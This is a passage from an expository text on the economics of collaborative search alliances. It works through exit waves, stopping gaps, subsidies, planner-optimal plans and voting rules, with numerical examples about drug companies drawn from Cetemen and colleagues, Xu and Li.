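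Cetemen and colleagues add that, with complementarities, a departure can make the remaining members search either more or less. Under the paper's formula, the remaining members always search more if costs are log-convex, because each then accounts for a larger share of the team's progress. Effort falls only if members depend on each other more strongly than the formula allows. Suppose that a pair's scope is the product of its members' scopes and that costs are k·exp(s²). Each member then chooses a scope of 1, the same as it would alone, because doubling its own scope doubles the pair's. If the pair's scope is instead the square of that product, each member chooses 1.41 and cuts back to 1 when its partner leaves.

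## Who leaves first, and who leaves at the same moment

A lone searcher with scope s and running cost c stops at a gap of s²/(2c). A member of an alliance also pays only its own cost, but the path moves with the scope of the whole alliance. If that scope is S and member i pays cᵢ per unit of time, the member's drawdown size is

Dᵢ = S²/(2cᵢ).

Everyone in the alliance shares the same S, so the member that pays the most has the smallest drawdown size. Cetemen and colleagues prove that this member leaves first. Its departure changes S and therefore everyone else's drawdown size. Some of them may then leave at the same moment, although they would have continued in the larger team.

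To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that three drug companies, A, B and C, each always search with a scope of 1, so an alliance's scope equals its number of members. If members choose their effort instead, the same method works with the scopes and costs that the effort condition gives for each alliance.

### Why the smallest drawdown size comes first

Suppose A's cost is 9 per unit of time, B's is 6 and C's is 2. When all three search, S² is 9 and the drawdown sizes are 0.5 for A, 0.75 for B and 2.25 for C.

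Cetemen and colleagues explain the order of departures by letting the companies respond to each other's plans in rounds. At first, each company assumes that the other two will search forever. Each then faces the same problem as a lone searcher, except that the path moves faster for the same money. Each plans to leave at its own drawdown size.

Next, each company learns what the others plan. A learns that B and C will both stay beyond a gap of 0.5, where A plans to leave, so A keeps its plan. B and C learn that A will leave at 0.5, so they need a new plan for what comes after.

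B and C have no reason to leave before A does. If B leaves at a gap of d while A is still searching, its expected payoff is d − 6d²/9, which rises until d reaches 0.75, so waiting until the gap reaches 0.5 is better than leaving at any smaller gap. If B doesn't like the team that remains once A has gone, it can leave at the same moment as A and still take the best result. The same holds for C.

The full team never reaches a gap beyond 0.5, so what B and C planned to do in the full team at those gaps makes no difference. Many different plans for B and C are therefore consistent with equilibrium, but they all lead to the same departures.

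The argument also needs a rule to exclude equilibria in which the companies all leave too early. Suppose all three plan to leave at a gap of 0.3. A company that stayed behind would be alone, and alone A would tolerate a gap of only 0.056, B 0.083 and C 0.25. None gains by staying when the others go, so leaving together at 0.3 is also an equilibrium, as is leaving together at any other gap from 0.25 to 0.5. Yet all three do worse at 0.3 than if they waited until 0.5. A expects 0.21 instead of 0.25, B 0.24 instead of 0.33, and C 0.28 instead of 0.44.

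Cetemen and colleagues exclude such outcomes by ruling out weakly dominated stopping rules. A rule is weakly dominated if another rule never does worse and sometimes does better. For A, leaving at 0.3 is dominated by staying until 0.5 and reconsidering if anyone leaves earlier. A loses nothing if the others leave at 0.3, because it can still go with them, and it gains if they stay. Once every company reasons this way, nobody leaves at 0.3, and the first departure can only be A's at 0.5.

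### How one departure sets off others

When A leaves, the gap is still 0.5 and the path ahead is the same, but moving along it costs B and C more. The three companies together covered 9 units of distance per unit of time. B and C cover only 4, and they still pay 6 and 2 per unit of time. A unit of distance now costs B 1.5 instead of 0.67. At that cost B tolerates a gap of only 0.333, which is smaller than the current gap, so B leaves too. C is then alone, and its cost per unit of distance is 2, up from 0.22 in the full team. Its drawdown size has fallen to 0.25, also smaller than the gap, so C leaves as well.

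To find the exit waves for any team:

1. Work out every member's drawdown size in the current alliance. The smallest is the gap at which the next wave starts.
2. Remove the member with that size, or all of them if several are tied.
3. Work out new drawdown sizes for those who remain, using the smaller alliance's scope and their costs in it.
4. Remove everyone whose new size is no larger than the gap at which the wave started. If anyone has gone, return to step 3.
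5. When nobody else wants to go, the wave is over. Start again from step 1 with whoever is left.

A second team has costs of 9, 3 and 0.5. A again leaves when the gap reaches 0.5, but B's new drawdown size is 4/6, or 0.667, so B stays until the gap reaches that size. C is then alone, with a drawdown size of 1, and stays longer still.

| Still searching | Next to leave | Its drawdown size with costs 9, 6 and 2 | Its drawdown size with costs 9, 3 and 0.5 |
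|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B and C | B | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| C | C | 0.25 | 1 |
| Result | | All leave at 0.5 | A leaves at 0.5, B at 0.667 and C at 1 |

The drawdown sizes in the full team don't correctly predict all the departures. With costs of 9, 6 and 2, these sizes are 0.5, 0.75 and 2.25, which wrongly suggests three separate departures. If B stayed until the drawdown reached 0.75 after A had left, it could expect to gain 0.25 in results at a search cost of 0.47. If C then searched alone until 2.25, it would gain 1.5 at a cost of 9. With costs of 9, 3 and 0.5, the full-team sizes give the right number of waves but the wrong gaps between them, because they have B leaving at 1.5 and C at 9.

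Recomputing the drawdown sizes only once is also a mistake. When only B and C are left in the team with costs of 9, 6 and 2, B is about to leave, which will reduce C's drawdown size from 1 to 0.25. A single recomputation would give only the first figure, which is well above the current gap, so C would seem to be staying.

In this model, nobody learns anything from a departure, since everyone has seen all the results. (In other models, companies leave together because one company's exit reveals bad news.) The companies that have just left also wouldn't want to regroup, because any smaller alliance they could form would make the search more expensive than it was in the team they left. Cetemen and colleagues note this in the 2021 draft for the case where members' scopes are added together.

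### How close costs must be for everyone to leave together

Identical members leave together, and so do members whose costs are close enough. How close the costs must be depends on how much the remaining members make up for one who leaves.

Suppose the three companies' costs differ only by a constant factor, with A's the highest and C's the lowest. In equilibrium all three search equally hard, so A leaves first. B and C leave at the same moment as A if A's costs are no more than a certain multiple of B's and no more than another multiple of C's. The table gives these multiples for fixed scopes and for the two cost functions used earlier.

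| Costs | Highest multiple of B's costs | Highest multiple of C's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Scope fixed at 1 | 2.25 | 9 |
| k·exp(s²) | 1.77 | 5.84 |
| k·exp(s), with equal shares of the work | 1.40 | 3.79 |

With fixed scopes, nobody makes up for a lost partner, so a departure does the most harm and even quite different companies leave together. With costs of k·exp(s), the remaining members make up for the whole loss, but each pays more because it does a larger share of the work. That added cost alone can set off a wave of departures. For this case, the supplement by Cetemen and colleagues correctly gives 1.40 (the cube root of e) for two wave patterns but misprints it as 4/3 for the other two.

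The supplement also compares two members who can adjust their scope with two who must each keep the scope they would choose alone. Cetemen and colleagues conclude that fixing the scope can make members who would otherwise leave together leave at different times. But they mistakenly believe that the equilibrium scope is the least costly for a pair, and correcting this error reverses their conclusion. With fixed scopes, the two leave together if one's costs are up to 4 times the other's. When they can adjust their scope and costs are k·exp(s²), the limit is 3.3.

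When costs differ only by a constant factor, a shortcut for finding the waves in a large team is to list the members from highest cost to lowest and calculate each one's drawdown size as if everyone above it had left. The first member starts a wave, which continues down the list until it reaches a member with a larger drawdown size than the starter's. That member starts the next wave. Here is an example with six companies, each with a fixed scope of 1.

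| Company | Cost | Members left when it has the highest cost | Drawdown size then | Leaves at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The first two waves are separate because company 3's cost is much lower than company 2's. Companies 3, 4 and 5 have different costs, but they leave together because once one leaves, too few remain to share the work for the others to stay.

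### When the member with lower costs leaves first

The first member to leave is the one with the highest total search cost per unit of time. This need not be the member with the highest cost for the same effort, because a member with low costs may search so much harder than its partners that its total cost is higher.

This happens in the example that Cetemen and colleagues use for complementarities, where two members have costs of exp(s) and exp(αs). When α = 2 and the members can easily replace each other's work (ρ = 0.5), the low-cost member chooses a scope of 1.33 at a cost of 3.79, while the high-cost member chooses 0.33 at a cost of 1.95. The low-cost member therefore has the smaller drawdown size, 0.074 against 0.144. When it leaves, the high-cost member loses the partner that did most of the searching, so it leaves too.

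If the members need each other's work (ρ = −1), their scopes are closer together, and the high-cost member bears the greater cost. It leaves first, at a gap of 0.073, and its partner goes on alone. From such cases, Cetemen and colleagues suggest that an outsider could infer whether two members are substitutes or complements by seeing whether they leave together or separately.

That inference is safe only within this family of costs. In the team with costs of 9, 3 and 0.5, the companies are perfect substitutes because their scopes add up, yet they still leave separately. The result for complements also depends on how the formula handles a member left on its own. With ρ = −1, it doubles a lone member's scope, which makes going on alone look attractive. Under the correction that Cetemen and colleagues suggest, with new weights for each alliance and a size factor of 1 for a lone member and 2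 for a pair, the high-cost member leaves at 0.292. Its partner's drawdown size when alone is smaller, at 0.271, so the two leave together even though they are complements.

### Why the order is fixed but the dates are random

The drawdown sizes depend on scopes and costs, which do not change while an alliance is intact, and not on the best result so far. A company with the smallest drawdown size when the best result is 1 therefore still has the smallest when it is 100. Because the path is continuous, the gap must pass through 0.5 before it reaches 0.667. So whatever the team finds, members leave in the same order, and the same members leave together.

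Only the path determines when the gap reaches those sizes. In the team with costs of 9, 3 and 0.5, A leaves after 0.028 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.023. A run of good results can keep the team together for much longer.

| Company | Leaves at a gap of | Expected best result | Expected time of departure | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.25 |
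| B | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.632 | 0.68 |

Companies that leave later get better results on average, but in many searches staying longer gains them nothing. When A leaves, the gap is 0.5, and C will stay until the gap is 1, so there is an even chance that the path reaches C's limit before it returns to the old best result. In half of all searches, therefore, all three companies end up with exactly the same result, even though C searches for about eight times as long as A on average in those cases.

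With independent draws, the membership of a wave becomes random, because members leave after good results and a single draw can exceed several members' standards at once. Suppose one of two companies would accept any result above 70 and the other any result above 80. After a draw of 75, only the first would leave, but after a draw of 90, both would. Cetemen and colleagues set up such a model in the supplement but find it too hard to solve in full.

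Companies with different costs can also leave together when the path is not continuous. Cetemen and colleagues expect the order of departures to hold after sudden improvements but not after sudden setbacks. If one dose turned out to be dangerously toxic, the gap could jump from 0.3 to 2, and A, B and C would all leave at once, even with costs of 9, 3 and 0.5. Results that arrive at intervals can also blur the pattern, though less as the intervals get shorter. An outsider who sees several companies quit a project after one disastrous trial therefore can't conclude that their costs were similar.

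### What a subsidy to one member does to the others

Because one departure can set off others, paying part of one company's costs can change when the others leave, and the effect depends on which company gets the money. The table starts from the team with costs of 9, 6 and 2 and lowers one company's cost at a time.

| Subsidy | A leaves at | B leaves at | C leaves at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
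| A's cost falls from 9 to 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B's cost falls from 6 to 3 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| C's cost falls from 2 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The subsidy to A keeps the whole team together for longer. It costs 3 per unit of time for an expected 0.0625 units, or about 0.19. The three companies' combined expected payoff rises by 0.35, and C gains 0.18 of this without receiving any money. C had the most to lose from A's departure, so it would benefit even if it paid some of A's costs itself.

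A subsidy to B does not help A, which leaves at the same time as before, but it helps C, which keeps a partner a little longer. A subsidy to C helps only C, because A and B have already left by the time it makes a difference.

Subsidies can also increase or reduce the number of waves. Lowering the search cost of the last member to leave can split a wave, as happens when C's cost falls to 0.5, while lowering the first member's cost can merge two waves. In the team with costs of 9, 3 and 0.5, lowering A's cost to 6 makes A stay until 0.75. B, which would have left at 0.667, now leaves with A at 0.75.

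### When later leavers earn less

The discussion so far has assumed that a company that leaves late gets the full value of its result. But in many markets, the first company to launch a product wins customers who are hard for later entrants to attract. Cetemen and colleagues study this effect in a team of two. The member who leaves first receives the full value of the best result at that time, and the one who leaves later receives only a share α of the value of its own. If both leave at the same moment, both receive the full value.

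The penalty does not affect the first to leave, so its drawdown size stays the same. It gives the other member two reasons to leave as well. Further improvements are worth only α times as much to it, which reduces its drawdown size when alone to α times the usual figure. It also loses the share 1 − α of everything the team has already found. If D is the reduced drawdown size, g the gap at which the partner left, and s and c the remaining member's own scope and cost, it goes on only if D is larger than g and

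c(D − g)²/s² > (1 − α)M.

The left-hand side is what it can expect to gain from further search, and the right-hand side is what it gives up by not leaving now. (A footnote in the 2022 version has the wrong sign for this loss, but the stopping rule in the text is correct.)

Suppose A has a cost of 4, B has a cost of 0.5, and each has a scope of 1. A leaves at a gap of 0.5. Without a penalty, B would always go on alone until the gap reached 1. The best result at the moment A leaves is exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.5, which gives the chances in the table.

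| Share that B keeps if it leaves later | B's drawdown size alone | B leaves with A if the best result is at least | Chance of this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | never | 0% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 2.03 | 2% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.23 | 64% |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.07 | 88% |
| 50% | 0.5 | any result | 100% |

Even a modest penalty can therefore make A and B leave together instead of separately. This happens most often after a successful search, when B has the most to lose. B never leaves before A, and in that sense the order of exits is still deterministic, as Cetemen and colleagues describe it. But whether B leaves with A or later now depends on what they have found, so the composition of the waves is no longer fixed.

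This dependence arises because the penalty applies to the whole result. Cetemen and colleagues also mention a version in which a late leaver loses only part of the improvement made since its partner left. In that version, B continues whenever its reduced drawdown size is larger than the gap at which A left, regardless of the best result so far. Who leaves in each wave is then fixed again.

The reward for leaving first does not make the companies race to get out, because B can watch A and leave at the same moment without penalty. If B left earlier, it would gain nothing and miss the rest of a search that is still worthwhile. A has no reason to hurry either, since it already leaves at the time that suits it best. This assumes that two companies that leave together both get the full reward. If only one could be first to market, B might do better to leave just before A, at least after a good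 result.

A race to leave can also start if partners who leave keep profiting from those who stay. Xu (2025), in *Strategic Exits in Stochastic Partnerships*, studies two partners in a project whose revenue rises and falls at random. One example is a start-up whose founders can stop working but keep their shares. Suppose that each partner receives revenue of 3 per unit of time and pays 1, making a profit of 2. If one leaves while the other stays, the one that leaves pays nothing and still receives 80 per cent of its earlier revenue, so its profit rises to 2.4. The other still receives 3 but now pays 2, so its profit falls to 1.

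Each partner therefore tries to leave before the other. If revenue is low, neither is tempted to leave, because the other would not carry on alone and the project would end. Xu shows that higher revenue can make both partners worse off, because it makes each willing to carry on alone, which gives the other a reason to leave. This happens when those who leave keep a large enough share of the revenue and the partners rely on each other moderately. If they rely on each other heavily, neither gains by leaving, and they cooperate. Xu also finds that both can gain if one partner commits to not leaving first, because they then stop trying to leave before each other.

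In the path model, by contrast, A doesn't care whether B keeps searching after A leaves. A drug company that kept access to its former partners' data would care, so it would have to weigh the savings from leaving early against the risk that its departure would end the search. We could then no longer tell from the drawdown sizes above when it would leave.

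## What the best joint plan would do differently

A company ignores the effect on its partners when it chooses its scope and when it leaves at its own drawdown size. After it leaves, they pay more for every unit of distance. The planner maximises the sum of the members' payoffs, so it takes both effects into account. The other rules stay the same.

### How hard each member should search

If the members' running costs add up to C and their scopes to S, a unit of distance costs the whole alliance C/S². The planner makes this as small as possible. One more unit of scope from member i adds cᵢ′(sᵢ) to C and 1 to S, so setting the derivative to zero gives

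2C/cᵢ′(sᵢ) = S for every member i.

Cetemen and colleagues show that the equilibrium condition differs from the best joint plan's only in that it uses the member's own cost, cᵢ(sᵢ), instead of C. More scope shortens the search for everyone, but each member counts only its own savings in running costs.

Because C and S are the same for all members, the planner's condition also gives them all the same marginal cost, so members with lower costs do more of the work. In equilibrium, members whose costs differ only by a constant factor all search equally hard, so the team divides the work badly as well as searching too little.

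Under the best joint plan, as in equilibrium, what happens after a departure affects when members should leave, but not how hard anyone should search before the departure. This follows from Cetemen and colleagues' proof, but it contradicts their explanation that the planner wants more effort partly because it helps the members who stay on later.

### Whether effort should fall as members leave

In equilibrium, the remaining members search harder after a departure. Cetemen and colleagues state in their 2021 draft that under the best joint plan these members should search less, because their effort now helps fewer partners.

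Identical members are a counterexample. If n of them each search at scope s, their total cost is n·c(s) and they cover n²s² units of distance per unit of time, so the cost per unit of distance is c(s)/(ns²). The scope that minimises this doesn't depend on n, so the planner wants each member to search as hard as it would alone. With costs of k·exp(s²), that scope is 1, compared with 0.58 in a three-member equilibrium. If one of the three leaves, the other two should stay at 1.

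A smaller team takes longer to cover the same distance, which the argument about fewer partners leaves out. Extra scope then saves time for fewer people, but more time for each. By the planner's condition, one more unit of scope is worth 2C/S, and a departure lowers both C and S. If members are identical, C and S fall in proportion, so 2C/S stays the same. It falls only if the departing member's cost per unit of scope was above the team's average.

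When costs differ, the planner lets the most expensive members leave first, so those who remain usually slow down. Suppose one company has costs of exp(s²) at scope s, and its partner's costs are 12 times as high. The planner wants a scope of 1.47 from the first and 0.68 from the second. When the more expensive company leaves, the other should slow down from 1.47 to 1. If the cheaper one left instead, its partner should speed up from 0.68 to 1.

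In the supplement, Cetemen and colleagues argue that the team's total scope falls when a member leaves. They conclude that each remaining member's scope falls too, but this does not follow. They also conclude that the planner wants more effort from every member than equilibrium produces. This is true of most teams but not of the pair above, where the company with higher costs would search at 0.71 in equilibrium. With these cost functions, the claim fails once one company's costs are about nine times the other's.

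### When each member should leave

Suppose n members of an alliance leave when the gap reaches d, and the others continue until it reaches some larger size. Let q be the alliance's total cost per unit of distance, C/S², and let q′ be the same figure for the smaller alliance that remains.

If the planner makes d slightly wider, each of the n members who leave there can expect a result that is better by the same amount. Together they gain n for each unit of gap. Reaching a gap of d takes d² units of distance on average, so the larger alliance has to cover another 2d units for each unit of gap. The smaller alliance would have covered that distance anyway, so the extra cost is only 2d(q − q′). The gain and the cost are equal at

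d = n/(2(q − q′)).

If nobody stays on, q′ is zero. For a lone searcher, the formula then gives the familiar s²/(2c).

As in equilibrium, the gaps and the order of departures do not depend on what the team finds. Cetemen and colleagues prove that the best order is unique except where members are interchangeable. For example, suppose two of three companies are identical and pairs work much better than teams of any other size. The planner would then drop one of the identical companies at the start, and it would not matter which.

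Equilibrium sometimes matches the best joint plan. If identical members each have a fixed scope, they leave together in equilibrium at a gap of S²/(2c), and the planner's formula gives the same gap. The 2021 draft implies that the planner always wants a longer search, but the 2022 version claims this only for some settings. The 2022 version's results that effort is too low and the gap too small apply to teams whose members can replace each other's work, with log-convex costs and scopes that are not at their limits.

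Effort is also weak in other teams. With identical members and the standard formula for combining scopes, the planner would choose the solo scope even when members need each other's work. Equilibrium effort is as far below that scope as it is under simple addition.

### Working backwards from the last alliance

To find the best plan, the planner must decide who leaves with whom as well as when. Ten companies could leave in more than 100 million patterns. The problem becomes much easier if the companies' costs differ only by a constant factor and an alliance's scope depends on its members' scopes but not on who they are.

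In that case, a company with lower costs should never leave before one with higher costs. If it did, the planner could swap their leaving times and have the cheaper company take over the other's scope, and the team would get the same results for less money. The planner therefore only needs to consider the full team, the team without its most expensive member, the team without its two most expensive members, and so on.

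Cetemen and colleagues show that the planner can then work backwards:

1. For each of these alliances, use the formula to find the best gap if all its members leave together and nobody stays on. The alliance with the largest gap is the last one to search.
2. For each larger alliance, find the best gap if it shrinks directly to the last one. The alliance with the largest gap comes just before it.
3. Repeat this until the full team is the answer.

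When the three companies A, B and C have a fixed scope of 1 and costs of 9, 3 and 0.5 respectively, a unit of distance costs the full team 12.5/9, or 1.389. It costs B and C together 3.5/4, or 0.875, and C alone 0.5. The best gap would be 3/(2 × 1.389), or 1.08, if the whole team left together, 1.143 for B and C, and 1 for C alone. The gap is largest for B and C, so they are the last alliance and leave together at 1.143. The only larger alliance is the full team, so A leaves at 1/(2 × (1.389 − 0.875)), or 0.973.

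C would search alone until the gap reached 1, but under the joint plan B keeps searching with C beyond that point. In equilibrium, B leaves when the gap reaches 0.667 because it ignores how much its staying helps C.

The six companies from the earlier example, with costs of 18, 15, 4, 3, 2 and 0.1, need three rounds. Each column after the second gives the gaps for one round.

| Alliance | Its cost per unit of distance | Gap if nobody stays on | Gap if company 6 stays on | Gap if companies 3 to 6 stay on |
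|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 1.17 | 2.57 | 2.34 | 1.66 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.96 | 2.59 | 2.31 | 1.27 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.57 | 3.52 | 3.20 | |
| 4 to 6 | 0.57 | 2.65 | 2.14 | |
| 5 and 6 | 0.53 | 1.90 | 1.18 | |
| 6 | 0.10 | 5.00 | | |

The largest gap in the first round is 5, so company 6 is the last to search. In the second round it is 3.2, for companies 3 to 6, and in the third it is 1.66, for the full team. Companies 1 and 2 therefore leave at 1.66, companies 3, 4 and 5 at 3.2, and company 6 at 5. The same groups leave in equilibrium, at 1, 2 and 5, so an outsider who saw only who left with whom could not tell the equilibrium from the best plan.

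### Who gains from the plan

For the team with costs of 9, 3 and 0.5, the expected payoffs follow from the same formulas as before.

| Company | Leaves at, in equilibrium | Leaves at, under the plan | Payoff in equilibrium | Payoff under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.973 | 0.250 | 0.026 |
| B | 0.667 | 1.143 | 0.438 | 0.558 |
| C | 1 | 1.143 | 0.684 | 1.045 |
| Total | | | 1.37 | 1.63 |

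The plan raises the total by 19 per cent, but A loses almost all of its payoff. With fixed scopes, the plan cannot make the search faster for A, and a gap of 0.5 was already best for A, so staying until 0.973 helps only B and C. A would do slightly better alone, with a payoff of 0.028, so it would join the plan only if the others paid it to stay. C gains 0.361 and could cover A's loss of 0.224 by itself.

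Most of the improvement comes from keeping the team together longer, and the exact pattern of departures matters little. If all three companies left at 1.08, their total payoff would be 1.62.

Cetemen and colleagues show that the total payoff under the best plan is the expected distance each alliance covers times that alliance's cost per unit of distance, summed over all alliances. The team's total search cost is the same sum, so a team that follows the best plan spends half of its members' combined results on the search, as a lone searcher does. In equilibrium, these three companies spend only 37 per cent.

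Cetemen and colleagues describe the best search as longer than the equilibrium one. Here it covers 31 per cent more distance but takes much less time. It ends after 0.195 units of time on average, compared with 0.632 in equilibrium, where C spends most of that time searching slowly alone.

### When members can also change their effort

The next table again covers two companies that can adjust their scopes. The lower-cost company has costs of exp(s²) at scope s, and the other's costs are that amount multiplied by the factor in the first column. In equilibrium, each chooses a scope of 0.71 while they search together.

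| How many times higher | Planned scope, cheaper company | Planned scope, other company | Gaps at which they leave in equilibrium | Gaps at which they leave under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | both at 0.607 | both at 0.736 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.89 | both at 0.303 | both at 0.510 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 0.77 | 0.121, then 0.184 | both at 0.296 |
| 12 | 1.47 | 0.68 | 0.051, then 0.184 | 0.152, then 0.184 |

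The planner keeps the two companies searching together up to a factor of about 10.4, compared with 3.3 in equilibrium. When the cheaper company ends up alone, it leaves at the same gap in both cases, because it has no partners whose interests it could ignore.

The company with higher costs gains from the plan in every row of this table. It has to stay longer, but its partner also searches much harder. When its costs are five times as high, for example, its payoff rises from 0.061 to 0.110.

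Cetemen and colleagues compare equilibrium with the best joint plan for three members whose costs are purely exponential. A's cost is exp(s), and B's and C's costs are exp(s) divided by constants. For the equilibrium, they again assume equal effort. For some values of these constants, the members leave one at a time in equilibrium, even though it would be best for all three to leave together.

Suppose B's costs are half of A's and C's are an eighth of A's. The figures below are based on the sum of the members' scopes. The paper averages them instead, which divides every gap and payoff by nine but does not change who leaves with whom.

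| Member | Leaves at, in equilibrium | Leaves at, under the plan | Payoff in equilibrium | Payoff under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.03 | 6.14 | 0.51 | 3.07 |
| B | 1.47 | 6.14 | 0.84 | 3.07 |
| C | 2.17 | 6.14 | 1.42 | 3.07 |
| Total | | | 2.77 | 9.21 |

The total scope in equilibrium is 2, shared equally. The planner would choose 6, with 1.08 from A, 1.77 from B and 3.16 from C. Marginal costs are equal under this plan, and an exponential cost equals its own marginal cost, so all three members have the same cost. They also leave with the same result, so their payoffs are equal.

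Nearly all of this improvement comes from effort. If the planner could choose only the leaving times and each alliance kept its equilibrium scopes, A would leave at 1.36 and the other two at 2.35. The total payoff would rise only from 2.77 to 3.04.

In equilibrium, the team gets only 30 per cent of the best total here, partly because exponential costs rise slowly enough to make a large increase in scope worthwhile. With three identical members and the steeper costs k·exp(s²), the team gets 65 per cent.

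The best plan also keeps members together when their costs differ by more than equilibrium allows. If A and B have the same exponential costs, all three members leave together under the best plan as long as those costs are at most 27 times C's, compared with 3.8 times in equilibrium. The supplement's conditions put the best plan's limit at about 9.5 because they contain 1/β₃ where the drawdown formula gives 2/β₃, where β₃ is the factor between A's costs and C's.

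## Teams whose members can pause and return, or must stop together

So far, each company has decided for itself when to leave, and none could come back. Real teams often work differently. A company may stop testing for a year, sell what it has, and start again when a partner finds something promising. Other teams sign an agreement to all stop on the same day.

### When members can pause and return

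In the 2023 version of Li's game, N companies search along one Brownian path. At every moment, each company divides its time between exploring the path and earning money from the best technology found so far. All discoveries are public, so a company that isn't exploring can still use whatever the others find. If it spends a share k of its time exploring, it earns

(1 − k)·e^M

per unit of time, where M is the best result so far. It discounts future earnings at a rate r. Exploring has no other cost than the profit that the company gives up in the meantime.

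In Li's model, a company that explores full time covers one unit of distance per unit of time, and N companies cover N units. Three companies therefore cover three times as much distance as one, whereas three equal companies in Cetemen and colleagues' simplest model cover nine times as much, so Li's companies gain less from exploring at the same time. Over each unit of distance, the path changes by μ on average, with random movements of size σ.

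Only the gap between the best and the current result matters here too. If every result were higher by the same amount, the profit from every technology and the cost of exploring would be multiplied by the same factor. The stopping gap therefore stays constant despite discounting, whereas it would change for a searcher who receives a single payment at the end. The constant gap depends on the form of the payoff. In *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (2021), team members face a similar choice between using a technology and improving it, but each innovation makes them less willing to work.

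If the companies maximise their joint payoff, they all explore full time up to a cutoff gap and stop completely beyond it. The cutoff is

(ln(1 + 1/γ₂) − ln(1 + 1/γ₁))/(γ₂ − γ₁),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the smaller and larger solutions of γ(γ − 2μ/σ²) = 2r/(Nσ²). It rises with N because a unit of distance always costs one company's profit for one unit of time, while all N companies can use what they find there.

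In this example, σ = 1, μ = −0.5 and r = 0.25. The table shows what one or two companies do when the gap starts at zero. The payoffs are multiples of what a company would earn by using its first technology forever.

| | Everyone explores full time up to | Exploration stops at | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company alone | 1.52 | 1.52 | 2.14 |
| Two companies with the same strategy | 0.41 | never quite (limit 1.91) | 2.94 |
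| Two companies taking turns | 0.53 | 2.37 | 3.27 |
| Two companies under the best joint plan | 2.49 | 2.49 | 3.48 |

### Why exploration slows but goes further

Li proves that in every Markov equilibrium, the encouragement effect leads at least one company to explore beyond the gap at which a lone company would stop, since a good result would bring its partners back. But the companies can't all follow a simple cutoff, exploring full time below some gap and not at all above it. If they did, two of them could not share the highest cutoff, because just below it exploring is barely worthwhile and each would rather leave it to the other, so one company would explore there alone. Its partners would accept the end of the search only if exploration at those gaps were worth nothing to them, since otherwise they would restart it themselves. The lone explorer would then be better off than its partners,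 which is impossible because the partners use the same discoveries and spend more time earning.

If all companies use the same strategy, they have to explore part time at some gaps. In the example, each of the two companies spends 29 per cent of its time exploring at a gap of 1, 5 per cent at 1.5 and 0.3 per cent at 1.8. Between gaps of 0.77 and 1.52, the pair explores less in total than one company would on its own. Close to 1.91, the share of time spent exploring falls in proportion to the square of the remaining distance. The gap then changes so slowly that it never reaches 1.91, and exploration never ends completely.

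The companies do better if they take turns exploring, as do players in some bandit games. When the gap is between 0.92 and 2.37, one company explores full time while the other earns. In return for exploring last, when prospects are worst, a company explores less at smaller gaps. If the companies swap roles often enough, they can both be better off than with identical strategies. Li proves that for two companies, no Markov equilibrium has a higher average payoff than this turn-taking equilibrium.

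### When encouragement outweighs free-riding

In a bandit game with a fixed set of options, a larger team learns faster, but no member can earn more than the best option pays. Li's path has no best option. A larger team explores further along it and finds better technologies, and the prospect of finding them makes exploring even more attractive. Li calls this the innovation effect.

How strong it is depends on whether profit rises along the path. Because profit is e to the power of the result, it grows on average by μ + σ²/2 per unit of distance. If that figure is negative, each company's payoff under the joint plan stays below some limit however large the team becomes. If it is zero, the payoff grows without limit as companies join. If it is positive, the payoff becomes infinite once the team reaches a size of

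r/(μ + σ²/2).

The equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy needs more than this. Encouragement overcomes free-riding in a large team only if profit rises along the path and the companies are patient enough. With θ = 2μ/σ², the exact condition is that θ is above −1 and

r < σ²θ²/(2(θ − ln(1 + θ))).

When both parts of the condition hold, the gap up to which everyone explores full time grows without limit as the team approaches the size at which payoffs become infinite. If either part fails, nobody in a large enough team explores full time at any gap. Adding another company to such a team makes the others cut back so much that total exploration falls and payoffs do not change.

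If σ² = 2 and μ = −0.99, profit rises by 1 per cent per unit of distance and the critical discount rate is 0.27.

| Number of companies | Everyone explores full time up to, r = 0.2 | Everyone explores full time up to, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0 |
| 19 | 3.29 | 0 |

Even the patient companies explore full time over a smaller range in a team of ten than in a pair. Encouragement is the stronger effect only close to the limit, which is 20 companies here.

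Patience also lowers the team size at which payoffs become infinite, which narrows the condition. If the path is flat or slopes upward, companies patient enough to meet the condition would have infinite payoffs even in a team of two. For the limit to reach ten companies, θ must be below about −0.96, so profit must rise along the path, but only very slowly. Li also suspects that encouragement could not outweigh free-riding if profit grew more slowly with the result than exponentially. The innovation effect is therefore a good reason to doubt that large teams always free-ride more, but weak evidence that they usually don't.

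### Voting on when to stop

Suppose that companies A, B and C, with costs of 9, 6 and 2 and a fixed scope of 1 each, agree that nobody may leave until enough of them vote to stop. In the full team, A wants to stop at a gap of 0.5, B at 0.75 and C at 2.25. The number of votes needed determines whose stopping point the team uses.

| Votes needed to stop | Team stops at | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff | Total |
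|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 2.25 | −2.81 | −1.13 | 1.13 | −2.81 |

When each company can leave on its own, all three leave at 0.5, as in the first row. Because B's cost is close to the average, a majority vote does better and comes very close to the best joint plan, in which all three stop together at 0.79. If stopping requires a unanimous vote, C can keep the others searching at a heavy loss, and A and B would refuse to join.

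These companies disagree only about costs, since a good result is worth the same to all of them. Voting works less well when members value the results differently.

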